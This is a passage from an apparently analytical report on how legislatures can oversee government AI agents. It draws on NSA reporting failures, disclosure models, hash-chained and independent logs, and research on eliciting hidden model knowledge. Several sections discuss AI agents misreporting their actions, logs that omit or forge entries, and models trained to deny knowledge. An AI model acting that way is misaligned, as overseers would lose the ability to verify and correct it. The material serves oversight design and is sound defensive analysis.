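| 9 January | Justice Department lawyers notice the discrepancy |
| 15 January | The department tells the court |
| 25 February | The NSA tells the intelligence committees |
| 5 March | The intelligence and judiciary committees receive court orders and government filings |
| 7 May | The NSA tells the intelligence committees that its review has found further problems |
| 25 June | Date of the NSA's review |
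| 19 August | Date of the government's full report to the court |
| 3 September | The committees receive the report and the review, and the court restores normal access |

The court heard about the alert list six days after the briefing, and the intelligence committees heard 41 days after the court did. The NSA's *Congressional Notification* (2009), dated 10 April, gives the date for the Senate committee. The ACLU's *NSA Memo* (2013), an entry in the civil liberties group's document catalogue, records a notice to the House committee on the same day the Senate committee was told.

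The notices varied in how much they disclosed. The April notice described improper searches by two analysts, and numbers that the NSA had put on an approved list without the required legal review. The NSA's *Congressional Notification* (2009) of 7 May mentioned "several issues" with access to the records and their handling, but gave no details and promised the final report as soon as it was complete. The committees may have learned more from the notices that the NSA gave orally. They received the full written account on the day the court lifted its restriction, too late to use in arguing to keep the restriction.

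Clapper (2013), then director of national intelligence, defended the government's record in *DNI Clapper Declassifies Intelligence Community Documents Regarding Collection Under Section 501*. He wrote that the committees had been "kept apprised" from February 2009 onwards and had received the court's opinions. The dates support this, but they also show that the committees depended on the executive at every step. Before 9 January, the Justice Department had no record of anyone in the executive branch outside the NSA knowing about the unapproved numbers, so the committees could hardly have learned of them from another department.

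Most members of Congress do not sit on those committees. In October 2009, as Congress debated whether to renew the law behind the programme, officials briefed the House intelligence committee. emptywheel's *NSA's Notion of Regaining Confidence* (2013), a critical blog post, examines that briefing as part of a series on officials' false and misleading statements to Congress. In December, the Justice Department was still writing to individual members about plans to make a detailed report available to all members, according to Lawfare's list of the released papers, and the public did not get access to the report until 2013.

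### False reports without a liar

The Justice Department argued that nobody at the NSA had meant to deceive the court, and Clapper later called the false descriptions "unintentional misrepresentations". The department had a reason to argue this, because criminal contempt would have required a wilful violation. And some NSA staff had known since May 2006 that the list contained unapproved numbers.

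Even so, the error could have survived without anyone lying. The staff who built the list knew what was on it but believed the lawyers had approved it. The lawyer who drafted the report knew the court's rule but misunderstood how the list worked. His reviewer noticed that the description left something out but assumed the lawyers knew best. Each new report could then repeat the last one, and anyone who compared the two would have found that they agreed.

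Walton found that, regardless of intent, the government had failed to make sure that the responsible officials understood the process and described it accurately. For more than two years, this failure had prevented both the government and the court from correcting the daily violations.

The benefits agency could mislead its committee in the same way. An engineer might report that the agent suspended no payments, meaning that it never wrote to the payments database. The committee would take this to mean that nobody lost a payment because of the agent. Because the engineer would believe his own statement, penalties for lying or an inquiry into who lied would do little about this kind of error. The committee would learn more by asking how he knows, what he counts as a suspension, and who else checked. In Robodebt, by contrast, officials held back legal advice that they knew about.

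### Reports to Congress that AI drafts

The US Department of Defense has begun using generative AI to draft reports that Congress requires. Emil Michael, its chief technology officer, said he loads the relevant papers into an AI tool and in five hours gets a report that "would otherwise take 200 hours of staffing time". The number of reports that Congress requires from the department grew from 500 in 2000 to about 1,400 in 2020, according to GAO figures cited in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* (Rogelberg, 2026).

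If all 1,400 reports took 200 hours each, they would use 280,000 hours of staff time a year. Many probably take less, but Congress has still created a real burden. Jacob Glassman, a deputy assistant secretary, told a conference about one team that had too few people to produce its report. He had told the team to use GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform, because he was not willing to tell Congress there would be no report. According to DefenseScoop (2026), the team returned about a week later and called the result "the best report we've written in the past five years".

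The department's case is strongest where the alternative is a late report or none. An annual report also repeats much of the previous year's, and software can copy unchanged passages without taking up an expert's time. Staff saved 195 hours, and if they spent even 20 of those checking each statement against its source, the report could be more accurate than one they wrote themselves.

It is unclear whether they do so, since neither official explains in their published remarks how staff check the drafts. Glassman did not identify the report, so outsiders cannot compare it with earlier ones, and the only people he quoted in its favour had produced it. The department did not respond to Rogelberg, who considers the quality of its AI-assisted work an open question. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* reports that some officials doubt the platform's results because of invented facts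 and bias. The department has said that the platform's Gemini model compares its answers with stored Google search results to prevent invented facts. This check could catch a wrong date for a well-known event but can't confirm how many times a classified system failed last year.

Critics can also point out that staff catch problems during the 200 hours. Some of that time goes on formatting and chasing signatures and could be saved without loss, but staff also telephone the people who run a programme, find that two offices use a word differently, and discover that last year's figure was wrong. An AI tool that drafts from a folder of papers will miss anything that was never written down, and it will probably repeat any error in the old reports it is given. The NSA's false description went into every report for more than two years, so a tool working from those reports would have found only support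 for it.

People wrote all of the NSA's reports, so human drafting doesn't guarantee accuracy. But drafting with AI adds a step between the records and the committee, and nobody can question the AI at a hearing about what it meant. AI also makes a polished report weaker evidence of effort. A committee could once assume that someone who had written 60 detailed pages had probably spent weeks on the subject. To keep that assurance, it would have to ask who checked each section and against which records.

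### Why a biased adviser becomes vague

Economists have studied how much a decision-maker can learn from an adviser who knows more and wants something different. In the best-known model, which Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published in 1982, the adviser can say anything and faces no penalty for lying.

Suppose the benefits agent's reliability is a number θ between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The agency knows θ, but the committee doesn't. After hearing the agency's report, the committee decides how much freedom to give the agent, also on a scale from 0 to 1. The committee wants the amount of freedom to equal θ, but the agency always wants slightly more, θ + *b*, where *b* is its bias. Each side's loss is the squared distance between the committee's choice and the one that side wanted.

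Suppose *b* is 0.05. If the committee believed any number it heard, an agency with a true value of 0.60 would report 0.65. The committee would learn to subtract 0.05, the agency would respond by adding more, and exact numbers would no longer be informative. Broad categories such as "poor", "fair" and "good" can still work, because most agencies that claimed the next category up would lead the committee to give the agent more freedom than the agencies themselves want.

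The width of the categories follows from the bias. When the committee hears a category, its best choice is the middle of that category. An agency whose true value lies exactly on a border must be indifferent between the two categories, because otherwise agencies on one side of the border would switch. The freedom it wants, the border plus *b*, must therefore lie halfway between the two midpoints. If the lower category has width *w* and the upper one has width *v*, the midpoints are *w*/2 below the border and *v*/2 above it, so:

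(v − w) ÷ 4 = b, which gives v = w + 4b

With a bias of 0.05, each category must be 0.2 wider than the one below it. Three categories have widths of *w*, *w* + 0.2 and *w* + 0.4, which must add up to 1, so *w* is about 0.13 and the borders fall at about 0.13 and 0.47. Four categories would need a total width of more than 1.2, so the agency can send at most three distinguishable messages. With a bias of 0.25 or more, the second category would have to be wider than the first by at least 1, the width of the whole scale, so the committee learns nothing.

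In the model, "poor" covers only 13% of the scale and "good" covers 53%, so the committee learns much more precisely where the agent stands when the agency reports against its own interest. Even vague reports cut the committee's average squared error in this example by about 81% compared with hearing nothing. Demanding more precise figures would not help the committee unless it also reduced the agency's bias or found a way to check the figures.

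The model suits an agency defending its budget better than it suits an AI system. It assumes that the sender knows the truth, but an AI agent may be unable to describe its own conduct accurately. It also assumes that the committee knows the size and direction of the bias, but with an AI agent both may be unknown, and both could change with the next version or the wording of the question. But an auditor can ask an AI agent the same question a thousand times about cases with known answers, which no official would tolerate, and measure how far its reports depart from the truth.

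### What silence reveals

Committees often want documents, which limits what agencies can claim. In separate 1981 articles, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom studied a sender of information who can't forge evidence but can withhold it.

Suppose the agency has tested its AI agent and scored it from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely, and the committee knows the test took place. If agencies never published their scores, the committee would assume an average of 50, so any agency with a higher score would do better to publish it. Silence would then mean a score below 50, or 25 on average, so agencies with scores above 25 would publish too. The average for the silent agencies would fall to 12.5, and the same reasoning would repeat until only an agency with the lowest possible score had no reason to publish. The committee should therefore treat silence as a score of 0.

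Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that this argument fails if the committee can't be sure the evidence exists. An agency that never ran a test has nothing to publish, and one with a bad score can pretend to be in the same position. Let *q* be the chance that there was no test, and put the scores on a scale from 0 to 1. An agency publishes if its score is above some threshold *t* and otherwise stays silent. At the threshold, its score must equal the average that the committee expects when it hears nothing:

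t = (q × ½ + (1 − q) × t × t/2) ÷ (q + (1 − q) × t)

The first part of the numerator represents agencies without a test, whose agents would score ½ on average. The second part represents agencies hiding a score below *t*. Solving for *t* gives:

t = √q ÷ (1 + √q)

| Chance that there was no test | Scores the agency hides (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| 50% | Below 41 |
| 25% | Below 33 |
| 1% | Below 9 |

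A register or a legal duty to keep a log is therefore useful even before anyone reads the contents, because it lets the committee know which evidence should exist. Until January 2009, the surveillance court had no reason to ask for a count of unapproved numbers on the alert list, so it could not infer anything from not having one. After the notice of 7 May, the intelligence committees knew that the NSA had found further problems, and could fault the agency if it never provided the details.

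An agency's silence is harder to interpret when the agency has a reason for it other than hiding bad news. For example, it may want to keep even a good test result from fraudsters. That reason doesn't apply if the committee can read the document in private.

The assumption that nobody can forge evidence is weak for AI systems. A language model can produce a plausible test report or log entry in seconds, so a document proves little unless the committee knows where it came from. The theory also treats every omission as a choice, which may not hold when AI writes the summary. The software may leave out a failed test because an official told it to, but it may also have missed the file or dropped the line to keep the summary short.

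### Deception and the chance of being caught

Jonathan Bendor, Serge Taylor and Roland Van Gaalen added monitoring to the analysis of government budgets in 1985. In their model, an agency may mislead legislators about its programme to get more money, but the legislators can monitor it and punish deception. How much the agency deceives them depends on its chance of being caught, the penalty and its attitude to risk.

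A much simpler calculation shows the main idea. Suppose the benefits agency would gain £2 million from a false report if nobody noticed, and lose £8 million from its budget if the committee found out. With a chance *p* of discovery, and an agency that cares only about the average outcome, lying pays when:

(1 − p) × 2 > p × 8

The agency gains by lying whenever *p*, the chance of discovery, is below 20%. Checking 30% of reports is not enough if each check finds a false statement only half the time, because the chance of discovery is then 15%. The committee could instead raise the penalty to £18 million, which would make a 10% chance of discovery enough, but officials might doubt that legislators would take that much from an agency that pays benefits. An agency can also exaggerate slightly, which is harder to detect and easier to excuse.

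The calculation applies fairly well to an agency or a vendor that knows the truth and is tempted to hide it. It explains little about the NSA's reports if, as the government maintained, nobody weighed the gain from a false description against the risk. It fits an AI agent even less well, because the agent has no budget to lose and may not change its conduct when a committee announces more checks. Checks could even make the agent's reports less honest if a vendor trains it to produce reports that reviewers approve, because the training may reward the kinds of false statement that reviewers miss. An agency that faces a penalty for passing on a false report, whether a person or an AI wrote it, still has a reason to check the agent's account before sending it to the committee.

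## Obtaining evidence the system cannot alter

The benefits agency can check its AI agent's account only against a separate record of what the agent did, and the committee needs such a record to check the agency. An independent record is evidence of a system's conduct that neither the system nor the agency being overseen can alter or select. The table lists five sources of outside evidence, roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

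| Source | In the benefits example | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Outside traces | Payments that reach claimants' banks, and letters that claimants keep | Why a payment fell |
| A log that a separate body keeps | Another department's record of every letter and payment that passes through its systems | Acts that take a different route |
| A tamper-evident log | The agent's own log, with a fingerprint of it at the audit institution | Acts that nobody entered |
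| Direct access | The auditor's own account on the payments database | Anything the database never held |
| Interviews | Telephone calls to people whose payments fell | What the software did out of their sight |

The order can change because a tamper-evident log costs little if the agency asks for one when it buys the system, but much more if someone has to rebuild old software to produce it.

### Traces outside the agency

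When the agency pays a claimant, her bank records the amount, and the agency can't edit the bank's copy. An auditor could ask the government's bank for a list of everyone who received less in November than in October. Suppose the list has 3,000 names, and the agency can show an officer's decision or another lawful reason for 2,960 of them. The other 40 may have lost money in suspensions that the log omits. The list covers cuts by any program, so it would also include the older program's suspensions, which the agency's display didn't show.

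Letters can also be checked against the printing firm's records. If the log shows 50,000 letters for the month and the firm billed for 51,200, someone has to account for the other 1,200. Matching totals are weaker evidence, because a log that omits 100 real letters and includes 100 that were never sent will still have the right total. The auditor should therefore match individual letters in both directions, from the log to the firm's records to find invented entries, and from the firm's records to the log to find omissions.

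It is much easier to prove a breach this way than to prove compliance. Zhao (2026) gives a short proof in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, which also applies to the benefits agent. Two months could have identical logs even if the agent suspended a payment in only one of them and left it out of the log. A reviewer who sees only the log must reach the same conclusion about both months, and "no suspensions" would be wrong about one of them. The bank's list would differ between the two months, but it must cover every claimant to prove compliance.

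Zhao therefore allows three verdicts on a claim such as "an officer approved every cut". The claim is contradicted if the records establish a single violation, supported if they cover every action and every action complies, and undecidable otherwise. When a claim is undecidable, the auditor should name the missing record so that the committee knows what to require next time. Zhao would have the auditor and the agency agree on the exact rule, the period, the records and the method of deciding before anyone opens a file.

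### A log that someone else keeps

The bank's list shows that a payment fell, but the evidence that an officer approved the cut is still in the agency's files. Zhao works through a similar problem with a made-up firm that claims a person approves every email its AI agent sends to outsiders. The agent keeps a log, a separate server records each approval, and a mail gateway records what goes out.

For one email, all three records agree on the recipient and the attachment. A second went out after a user clicked "confirm" in the agent's own chat window, but the approval server has no record of an approval, so the firm's claim is false. For a third, the server's log for that hour no longer exists, so the auditor can't tell whether anyone approved it. The gateway also recorded four emails from the agent's account, while the agent's log lists three. Other people could use that account, so the gateway's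 record doesn't show who sent the extra one.

The benefits agency's officers should likewise record their approval of cuts in a system that the agent can't write to, and each approval should specify the claim and the amount. An approval for "the overdue claims" would not show that the officer had agreed to cut claim 50731 by £40. Even a precise approval doesn't prove that the officer understood it.

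In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how much difference a second record makes. They studied harnesses, the programs that connect an AI model to its tools and usually also write the log. None of the 16 agent frameworks they examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. AI models made that judgment by reading the source code, and a model from another vendor agreed on 15 of the 16. People checked a sample of the models' other judgments, but not this one.

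Logs can lose entries without any tampering. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for programming tasks, accepts one tool request at a time. When a model sent three at once, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection in its log. In 19 of 28 runs, the log was missing requests that the model had made but still looked complete.

Dai and colleagues found the gaps because they kept a second log outside the harness, recording what passed between it and the model. They then removed, changed or invented one item in each of 66 logs. Checking each log against its second log, and the reverse, exposed 64 of the alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. Without a second log, the best AI reader noticed 49% of the alterations in another set of logs and wrongly suspected 5% of the clean ones. Human readers, voting in threes, noticed 37% and wrongly suspected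 10%. The runs were short programming tasks, so the exact rates may not carry over to benefits work, but a log with a missing entry will look just as complete to a reader at the benefits agency.

For the benefits agent, the department that runs the government's payment and mailing systems could keep the second log, or the audit institution could keep it by running the connection between the agency and the vendor's model. The vendor may already have a copy. In the experiment, the model provider's stored copy of every exchange matched the outside log exactly. A vendor's copy is a good check on the agency but a weaker check on the vendor's own product.

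A second log also duplicates claimants' private information, so Zhao advises keeping only the fields needed to test the claim. From December 2027, European law will require many high-risk AI systems to record events automatically. Zhao points out that the law doesn't specify which records would settle a given claim, so a legislature that wants a second log will have to ask for one.

### How chained hashes expose a changed entry

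If the agency has to keep the log itself, the committee can at least make later changes visible with a hash chain. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from data. In a hash chain, the program computes each entry's hash from the entry and the previous entry's hash. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces the idea to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping. A related method protects Certificate Transparency, a set of public logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity.

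In a toy hash chain, a comparison has the code 14, a letter 21 and a suspended payment 58. Multiplying the previous hash by 7, adding the new entry's code and keeping the last two digits gives the new entry's hash. The first entry uses 0 as the previous hash.

| Entry | Act | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Letter | 7 × 0 + 21 = 21 | 21 |
| 2 | Suspended payment | 7 × 21 + 58 = 205 | 05 |
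| 3 | Letter | 7 × 5 + 21 = 56 | 56 |
| 4 | Comparison | 7 × 56 + 14 = 406 | 06 |

Suppose someone now changes the suspension in entry 2 to a letter. The hash for that entry should become 68, so the old value of 05 reveals the change. If he corrects it to 68, the hash for entry 3 is wrong, because it should now be 97. He has to recalculate every hash that follows, and the chain then ends in 93 instead of 06. An auditor who wrote down 06 the night before will know that someone has changed the log.

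With only 100 possible hashes, a forger could find a set of changes that still ends in 06. Real logs use functions such as SHA-256, which has so many possible values that nobody can find a match in practice. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system for controlling AI agents' permissions. The system also numbers its log entries, so its checking program can tell a missing entry from an altered one. Its hashes don't depend on the stored personal details themselves, so an agency can erase those details without breaking the chain.

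*Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports a test in which a check caught all 500 attempts to tamper with ten-entry logs, 100 in each of five ways. However, the simulated attacker did not know the secret key used in the hashes, and an agency that runs its own log would know it. Anyone with full control of a log can change an entry and recalculate the later hashes so that the chain passes every check. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for genetic designs, acknowledges this weakness in the system's own log and notes that cutting off the end of a chain leaves a shorter chain that is still valid.

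The remedy is to give the latest hash and the number of entries to someone outside the agency. If the benefits agency sent both to the audit institution every hour, it could secretly rewrite only the entries made since the last message, about 280 at the agent's average pace. Each message would be a few dozen characters long and would reveal nothing about any claimant.

Even so, the hash chain protects only what someone entered in the log. Dai and colleagues made a harness write false logs as it ran, leaving out the model's reply in 14 runs and inventing a sentence in another 14. All 28 logs passed the hash chain's check. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) similarly argues that when the operator keeps the logs, being able to detect tampering doesn't remove the need to trust the operator. A committee told that a log is "tamper-proof" should ask what other record would show an act that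 the log left out.

### Direct access and interviews

An auditor with read-only accounts on the payments database and the mailing system can choose records herself, without asking the agency to fetch them. She can also inspect the agent's settings. If a technician has left the agent's account with permission to change payments, she can see that in minutes, although the settings don't show what the agent actually did. She should also have a separate copy of the agent, so that she can run test cases without affecting real claims.

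This access requires more work and carries more security risk than obtaining a list from a bank. The auditor needs training on each system, and her accounts give an intruder another way in. The agency could also watch what she opens and alter related files before she reaches them. To make that harder, she could copy a whole month's data at the start and work from the copy. The copy would still come from a database that the agency controls, so she should compare part of it with the bank's records.

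Interviews take the most time per case, but they can uncover things that no system recorded. GAO's *AI Strategy* (2026), which covers GAO's own use of AI, rules out using AI to replace site visits and first-hand evidence. In the benefits case, the auditor could draw 200 names at random from the bank's list of people whose payments fell, so that the agency could not choose whom she speaks to. At half an hour each, the calls would take about 100 hours.

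Claimants might tell the auditor that a letter went to an old address, that they threw it away because they thought it was a scam, or that the agent made a phone call that appears in no log. But people forget dates, and few can say whether software or an officer stopped their money. Those hurt most by a suspension may also be the hardest to reach, for example because they have lost their home or phone. The auditor should report how many people she failed to reach, and try to find some of them through advice centres.

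### Why two logs can be little better than one

An agency under suspicion may offer the committee more records, but these help only if they miss violations for different reasons. If two records each miss 10% of violations and their failures are independent, both will miss only 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of violations.

Now suppose that a common fault blinds both records in 5% of cases. Each record still misses 10% overall, so outside those cases it must miss 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or about 5.3%, for reasons of its own. The share that both miss is:

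0.05 + 0.95 × (0.05 ÷ 0.95)² ≈ 0.053

Out of 1,000 violations, 53 would escape both records instead of 10. More records of the same kind would barely help.

| Records | Violations that all of them miss |
|---|---|
| One | 10% |
| Two, independent | 1% |
| Two with a common fault | 5.3% |
| Three with the same common fault | 5.0% |
| Two with a common fault, and an independent one that misses 40% | 2.1% |

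The third record in the last row is four times as likely to miss a violation as either of the other two, yet it helps far more than another log with the common fault. Interviews with claimants are often like this, because claimants overlook a lot but a software failure doesn't affect their memories.

Two records can easily share a fault by accident. The agent's log and the agency's display might both take their data from one feed, so both would go blank when it stopped. Both records might also use a definition of "suspension" that leaves out the older program's suspensions. Or one record might copy the other's errors, much as the NSA's reports on its alert list repeated the same false description. The committee should therefore ask where each record gets its data and who decided what it counts.

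An auditor can also test whether the two records share a fault by planting 1,000 invented violations in a test copy of the system. At these miss rates, about 10 violations should be missing from both records if the records are independent, and about 53 if they share the fault. With only 100 planted violations, the expected numbers would be about 1 and 5, and chance could easily hide the difference.

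### Asking a model what it knows

Some records make sense only to the system that produced them. An AI agent might leave itself a note such as "treat like the March cases", and nobody else may know which cases those are. The agency can reduce this problem by making the agent fill in fixed fields such as the claim number and the two incomes. The agency can't do the same for the calculations inside the model, which are long lists of numbers. The auditor can ask the agent to explain them, but she would have to check its answer, which is a self-report.

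*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes a model that predicts what a set of cameras will show and a planning program that picks the actions with the best-looking predictions. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras. The model's predictions take the tampering into account, but the picture on the screen looks fine. The center wanted a way to make the model report the tampering. It presented this as an open problem and considered it central to making AI systems pursue what people want.

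People can reward correct answers only when they know what is correct. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) distinguishes a "direct translator", which reports what the model's internal state represents, from a "human simulator", which reports what a person would conclude from the visible evidence. The two give the same answers when the person's evidence is good, so training on those cases can produce either one.

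For example, the benefits agent's internal state might reflect that an unanswered letter leads to a suspension, while the officer's screen still shows the claim as active. If asked whether the claimant will be paid, a direct translator would answer no and a human simulator would answer yes. An auditor's known-answer tests would reveal the difference only if they included cases where the screen is wrong.

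Researchers have made progress since 2021. *Split Personality Training* (2026) reviews studies that found signs of the truth inside models whose answers were unreliable. In some of these studies, a probe (a simple program that reads a model's internal activity) recovered the right answer when the model had given a wrong one.

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One model wrote replies suited to a female user but, when asked, denied knowing the user's sex. The researchers tested techniques to help an AI auditor guess the secret, and many worked better than simple baselines. The most effective ones gave the model the opening words of an answer and let it finish. The researchers could check the guesses because they had planted the secrets, but an auditor questioning the benefits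 agent would often have no known answer to check against.

Probes can also mislead. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) found that a probe can fail even when a simple method could recover the truth from the model's internal activity. Ordinary validation may not expose this failure, so the tests have to include cases where the truth and whatever else the probe might be measuring would give different answers.

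Public auditors would find this work hard to copy. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) trained a separate lie-detection probe for each of four models that anyone can download and examine. Only one of the four had examples of all three kinds of lie held back for testing. An auditor of a commercial model would need the vendor to provide access to the model's internals, and might need a new probe after every update.

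Newer models may not make the task easier. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. For now, a committee should treat a model's account of its own conduct as a lead to follow up in other records.

### Technical staff for the legislature

Someone has to choose these records, obtain them and notice when two of them share a fault. The US Congress once had its own technical advisers in the Office of Technology Assessment, which studied the likely effects of new technologies. Congress created the office in 1972 and stopped funding it in 1995. If Congress revived it in the same form, it could help a committee write a mandate or judge a vendor's test results, but it would need different staff and powers to search an agency's logs.

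GAO already has the auditors, along with a chief scientist and an Innovation Lab that tries out new AI tools. In its strategy, GAO rates its own use of AI in five areas as foundational, developing or advanced. It rates none of them advanced, and it puts its data and infrastructure at the lowest level. These ratings concern GAO's own tools, so they are only indirect evidence of how well it can audit someone else's, but they suggest that an audit institution can't simply buy the necessary skill in a year.

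O'Keefe would support his approval procedure by giving Congress an AI research office with a permanent group of experts. As on a committee, the majority and the minority would each have their own staff, and some nonpartisan staff would serve both. The majority would get more money, but the minority's share would be protected. Staff with security clearances could examine classified systems on secure computers, and members could try out prototypes there.

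One advantage of separate party staffs is that the opposition could investigate a system that the majority would rather leave alone. But the two staffs could also produce contradictory reports that most members have no way to judge. And if both worked from the same agency documents, their agreement would be weak evidence, because an error in those documents could mislead both. O'Keefe expects the office to run some evaluations itself but to rely heavily on those of outside groups and the executive. He wants its staff to question whether those evaluations are sound.

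### AI tools for overseers

A committee with few experts could also use AI. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo argues that AI could let legislators give agencies far more attention. Congress would load an agency's rules and supporting documents into a system that its staff could question in ordinary language. They could ask which assumptions drive a cost estimate, or how the estimate would change if those assumptions were different. The system could also alert a member when an agency starts to read its powers more broadly, years before a lawsuit would reveal the change.

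Caputo argues that AI reviewers could examine every decision an agency's system makes, where people could manage only a sample. Checking work generally costs less than producing it, and an auditor can reuse a good test on thousands of decisions. Caputo accepts that his proposal fails if the cost of audits rises as fast as the complexity of the systems.

He also accepts that no tool can make legislators want to oversee. Some avoid oversight because it hurts them politically, or because they would rather blame an agency for an unpopular result than share responsibility for it. These legislators could ignore an AI system's alerts even if they arrived every day. A legislature could make the alerts harder to ignore by also sending them to the minority and the audit institution at the same time.

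Agencies also produce most of the records that such a tool would read. If the benefits agency's files omit 40 suspensions, the tool's answers about November will omit them too. The committee would have to load the bank's list as well. Caputo suggests that a revived technology office or the Center for AI Standards and Innovation could supply independent analysis. O'Keefe thinks Congress should not depend on the center, because it is part of the executive branch.

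Another objection is that the tool may share the errors of the system it checks. Suppose the benefits agent and the committee's tool run on the same model, which wrongly counts a loan from a parent as income. The agent sends a claimant an unjustified letter, and the tool does not flag it. Caputo concedes that AI overseers may bring errors and biases of their own.

Buying the tool from a different vendor should reduce the overlap, but perhaps not by enough. In experiments by Dai and colleagues, AI readers from three vendors all overestimated the share of their evidence that had support beyond the agent's own words, by 18 to 55 percentage points. Between 4% and 15% of the passages they quoted did not appear in the material. Giving them the second log did not help them identify what had gone wrong in a run, although a fixed procedure for comparing the two logs caught nearly every alteration.

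The committee's staff should therefore use ordinary software to match the agent's log against the records of banks and printers. An AI tool is better suited to finding passages for a person to read, and staff can search the original document for each quotation before relying on it. Before trusting the tool to judge individual letters, they should test it on errors the benefits agent has already made, because the tool is most likely to share those errors.

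## Compelling answers and enforcing the limit

A committee can compare the AI agent's log with a bank's records only if someone hands over both, and the agent can keep running even after the committee finds that it broke its mandate. Legislatures have eight main tools for getting evidence and enforcing limits, but a committee can use few of them on its own.

| Tool | Who must agree | How fast it works | Does it stop the system? | How an agency can resist |
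|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and hearings | The committee | Days or weeks | No | Vague answers, absent witnesses |
| Orders for documents and subpoenas | The committee or its chamber | Weeks if the agency complies, years if it goes to court | No | Claims of secrecy, partial releases |
| Contempt | The whole chamber, and often a prosecutor or judge | Days to years | No | The government declines to prosecute its own officials |
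| Funding conditions and bans | Both chambers and the president in the US, or a parliament's majority | Usually the next budget | Yes, if the ban covers all the money | A new name, or money from another budget |
| Expiry dates | Nobody, once they are law | On the date | Yes | Pressure for an extension, or a claim to some other legal power |
| Amending or repealing the law | The same people as for any law | Months or years | Yes | A veto, or a narrow reading of the new law |
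| Court action | A judge, and usually someone the system has harmed | Weeks for an urgent order, years for a final ruling | Yes, if the judge orders it | Appeals, or a settlement with whoever sued |
| Removal of officials | A majority in a parliament, or the House and two-thirds of the Senate in the US | Days to months | No | Party loyalty, or a successor who keeps the system |

A committee should start work on a funding ban or a new law while it is still asking questions, because most of the tools that stop a system are slow and the ones a committee can use quickly don't stop it.

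In February 2020 a court in The Hague stopped the Dutch government from using SyRI, a system that combined government records to flag possible welfare fraud. The court found that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, partly because nobody outside the government could check how the system worked. The government did not appeal. Campaign groups had brought the case about two years earlier, and parliament had no control over its timing. American legislators can rarely bring such a case themselves, because the Supreme Court held in *Raines v. Byrd* (1997) that individual members generally can't sue over an injury to Congress's powers.

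### What Congress can compel and stop

Congress's power to demand evidence rests on *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927). A Senate committee was investigating why Harry Daugherty, who had just resigned as attorney general, had not prosecuted people involved in a scandal over oil leases. It summoned his brother Mally, who ran a bank in Ohio. When Mally ignored two subpoenas, the Senate sent an officer to arrest him.

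The Supreme Court upheld the arrest. It reasoned that Congress needs information to legislate sensibly and that people who have it don't always volunteer it, so the power to make laws includes the power to compel evidence. The inquiry must concern a subject Congress could legislate on. An investigation of an AI system easily meets that condition, because Congress can always consider changing the system's mandate. But the ruling came almost three years after the subpoenas.

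*Trump v. Mazars* (2020) added conditions for congressional subpoenas of a president's personal papers. Three House committees had subpoenaed President Trump's financial records from his accountants and two banks. The Court told judges to consider whether Congress could get the information elsewhere, whether the subpoena was broader than necessary, how strong the evidence of a legislative purpose was, and how much the subpoena would burden the president. The accountants began handing over records in 2022, more than three years after the first subpoena.

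An agency's action log is an official record, so the *Mazars* test shouldn't apply to it directly. A committee would still be wise to draft its subpoena as if the test applied, because a demand for every entry from the agent's account in November is much easier to defend than one for "all documents relating to AI".

Committees can also subpoena a vendor, though the executive may intervene. In 1976 a House subcommittee demanded letters in which the FBI had asked the telephone company AT&T for wiretaps. AT&T was ready to comply, but the Justice Department sued to stop it, and an appeals court told the department and the subcommittee to negotiate. The executive could likewise sue to stop a willing vendor from sharing the benefits agent's logs.

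If an official ignores a subpoena, the House or Senate can hold them in contempt and ask the Justice Department to prosecute, but the department serves the same president as the official. In June 2012 the House held Attorney General Eric Holder in contempt for withholding documents about a failed operation against gun trafficking. The department declined to prosecute. The House then sued for the documents, and the two sides settled the case in 2019. Either chamber can also arrest a witness itself, but neither has done so since the 1930s.

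Stopping a system is harder than getting evidence about it. In *INS v. Chadha*, the Supreme Court struck down the one-chamber veto, which the House had used to cancel a decision letting Jagdish Chadha, an immigrant who had overstayed a student visa, stay in the country. Congress therefore has to pass a law to stop a system, and if the president vetoes it, overriding the veto takes a two-thirds majority in each chamber. If every member votes, a president who wants to keep an AI system needs the support of only 34 senators or 146 representatives.

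In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court struck down a 1985 requirement that GAO's head, the comptroller general, calculate spending cuts that the president then had to make. The Court held that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws. Congress therefore can't give GAO the power to order an agency to shut off its AI system. Making an agency's funding depend on a GAO report is less clearly forbidden. When President George W. Bush signed a version of the Secure Flight condition, he said he would treat GAO's part in it as advisory.

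Congress can remove an official by impeachment, but removal requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate. The House impeached the homeland security secretary, Alejandro Mayorkas, by one vote in February 2024, and the Senate dismissed the charges two months later without a full trial. Congress can't avoid that requirement by stopping an official's pay. In *United States v. Lovett* (1946), the Supreme Court struck down a budget clause that barred salaries for three named employees, because it punished them without a trial.

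### Ministers, papers and confidence votes

In a parliamentary system, a minister's duty to answer for the department includes its software and vendors. NHS England, which runs the health service in England, gave a data watchdog incorrect information about who could use one of its data platforms. The health innovation minister, Preet Kaur Gill, told a committee she was "very sorry", according to Digital Health's *Health minister apologises for NHSE error on FDP data access* (2026). She called the mistake a documentation error and said it had not affected the platform's safeguards.

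The apology showed that MPs had someone to question, but it was weak evidence that the safeguards had worked, since a minister usually repeats what officials have told her. By November a different minister, James Frith, was answering for the platform. British ministers who knowingly mislead Parliament are expected to offer to resign, but that rule doesn't cover a minister who passes on a false report in good faith.

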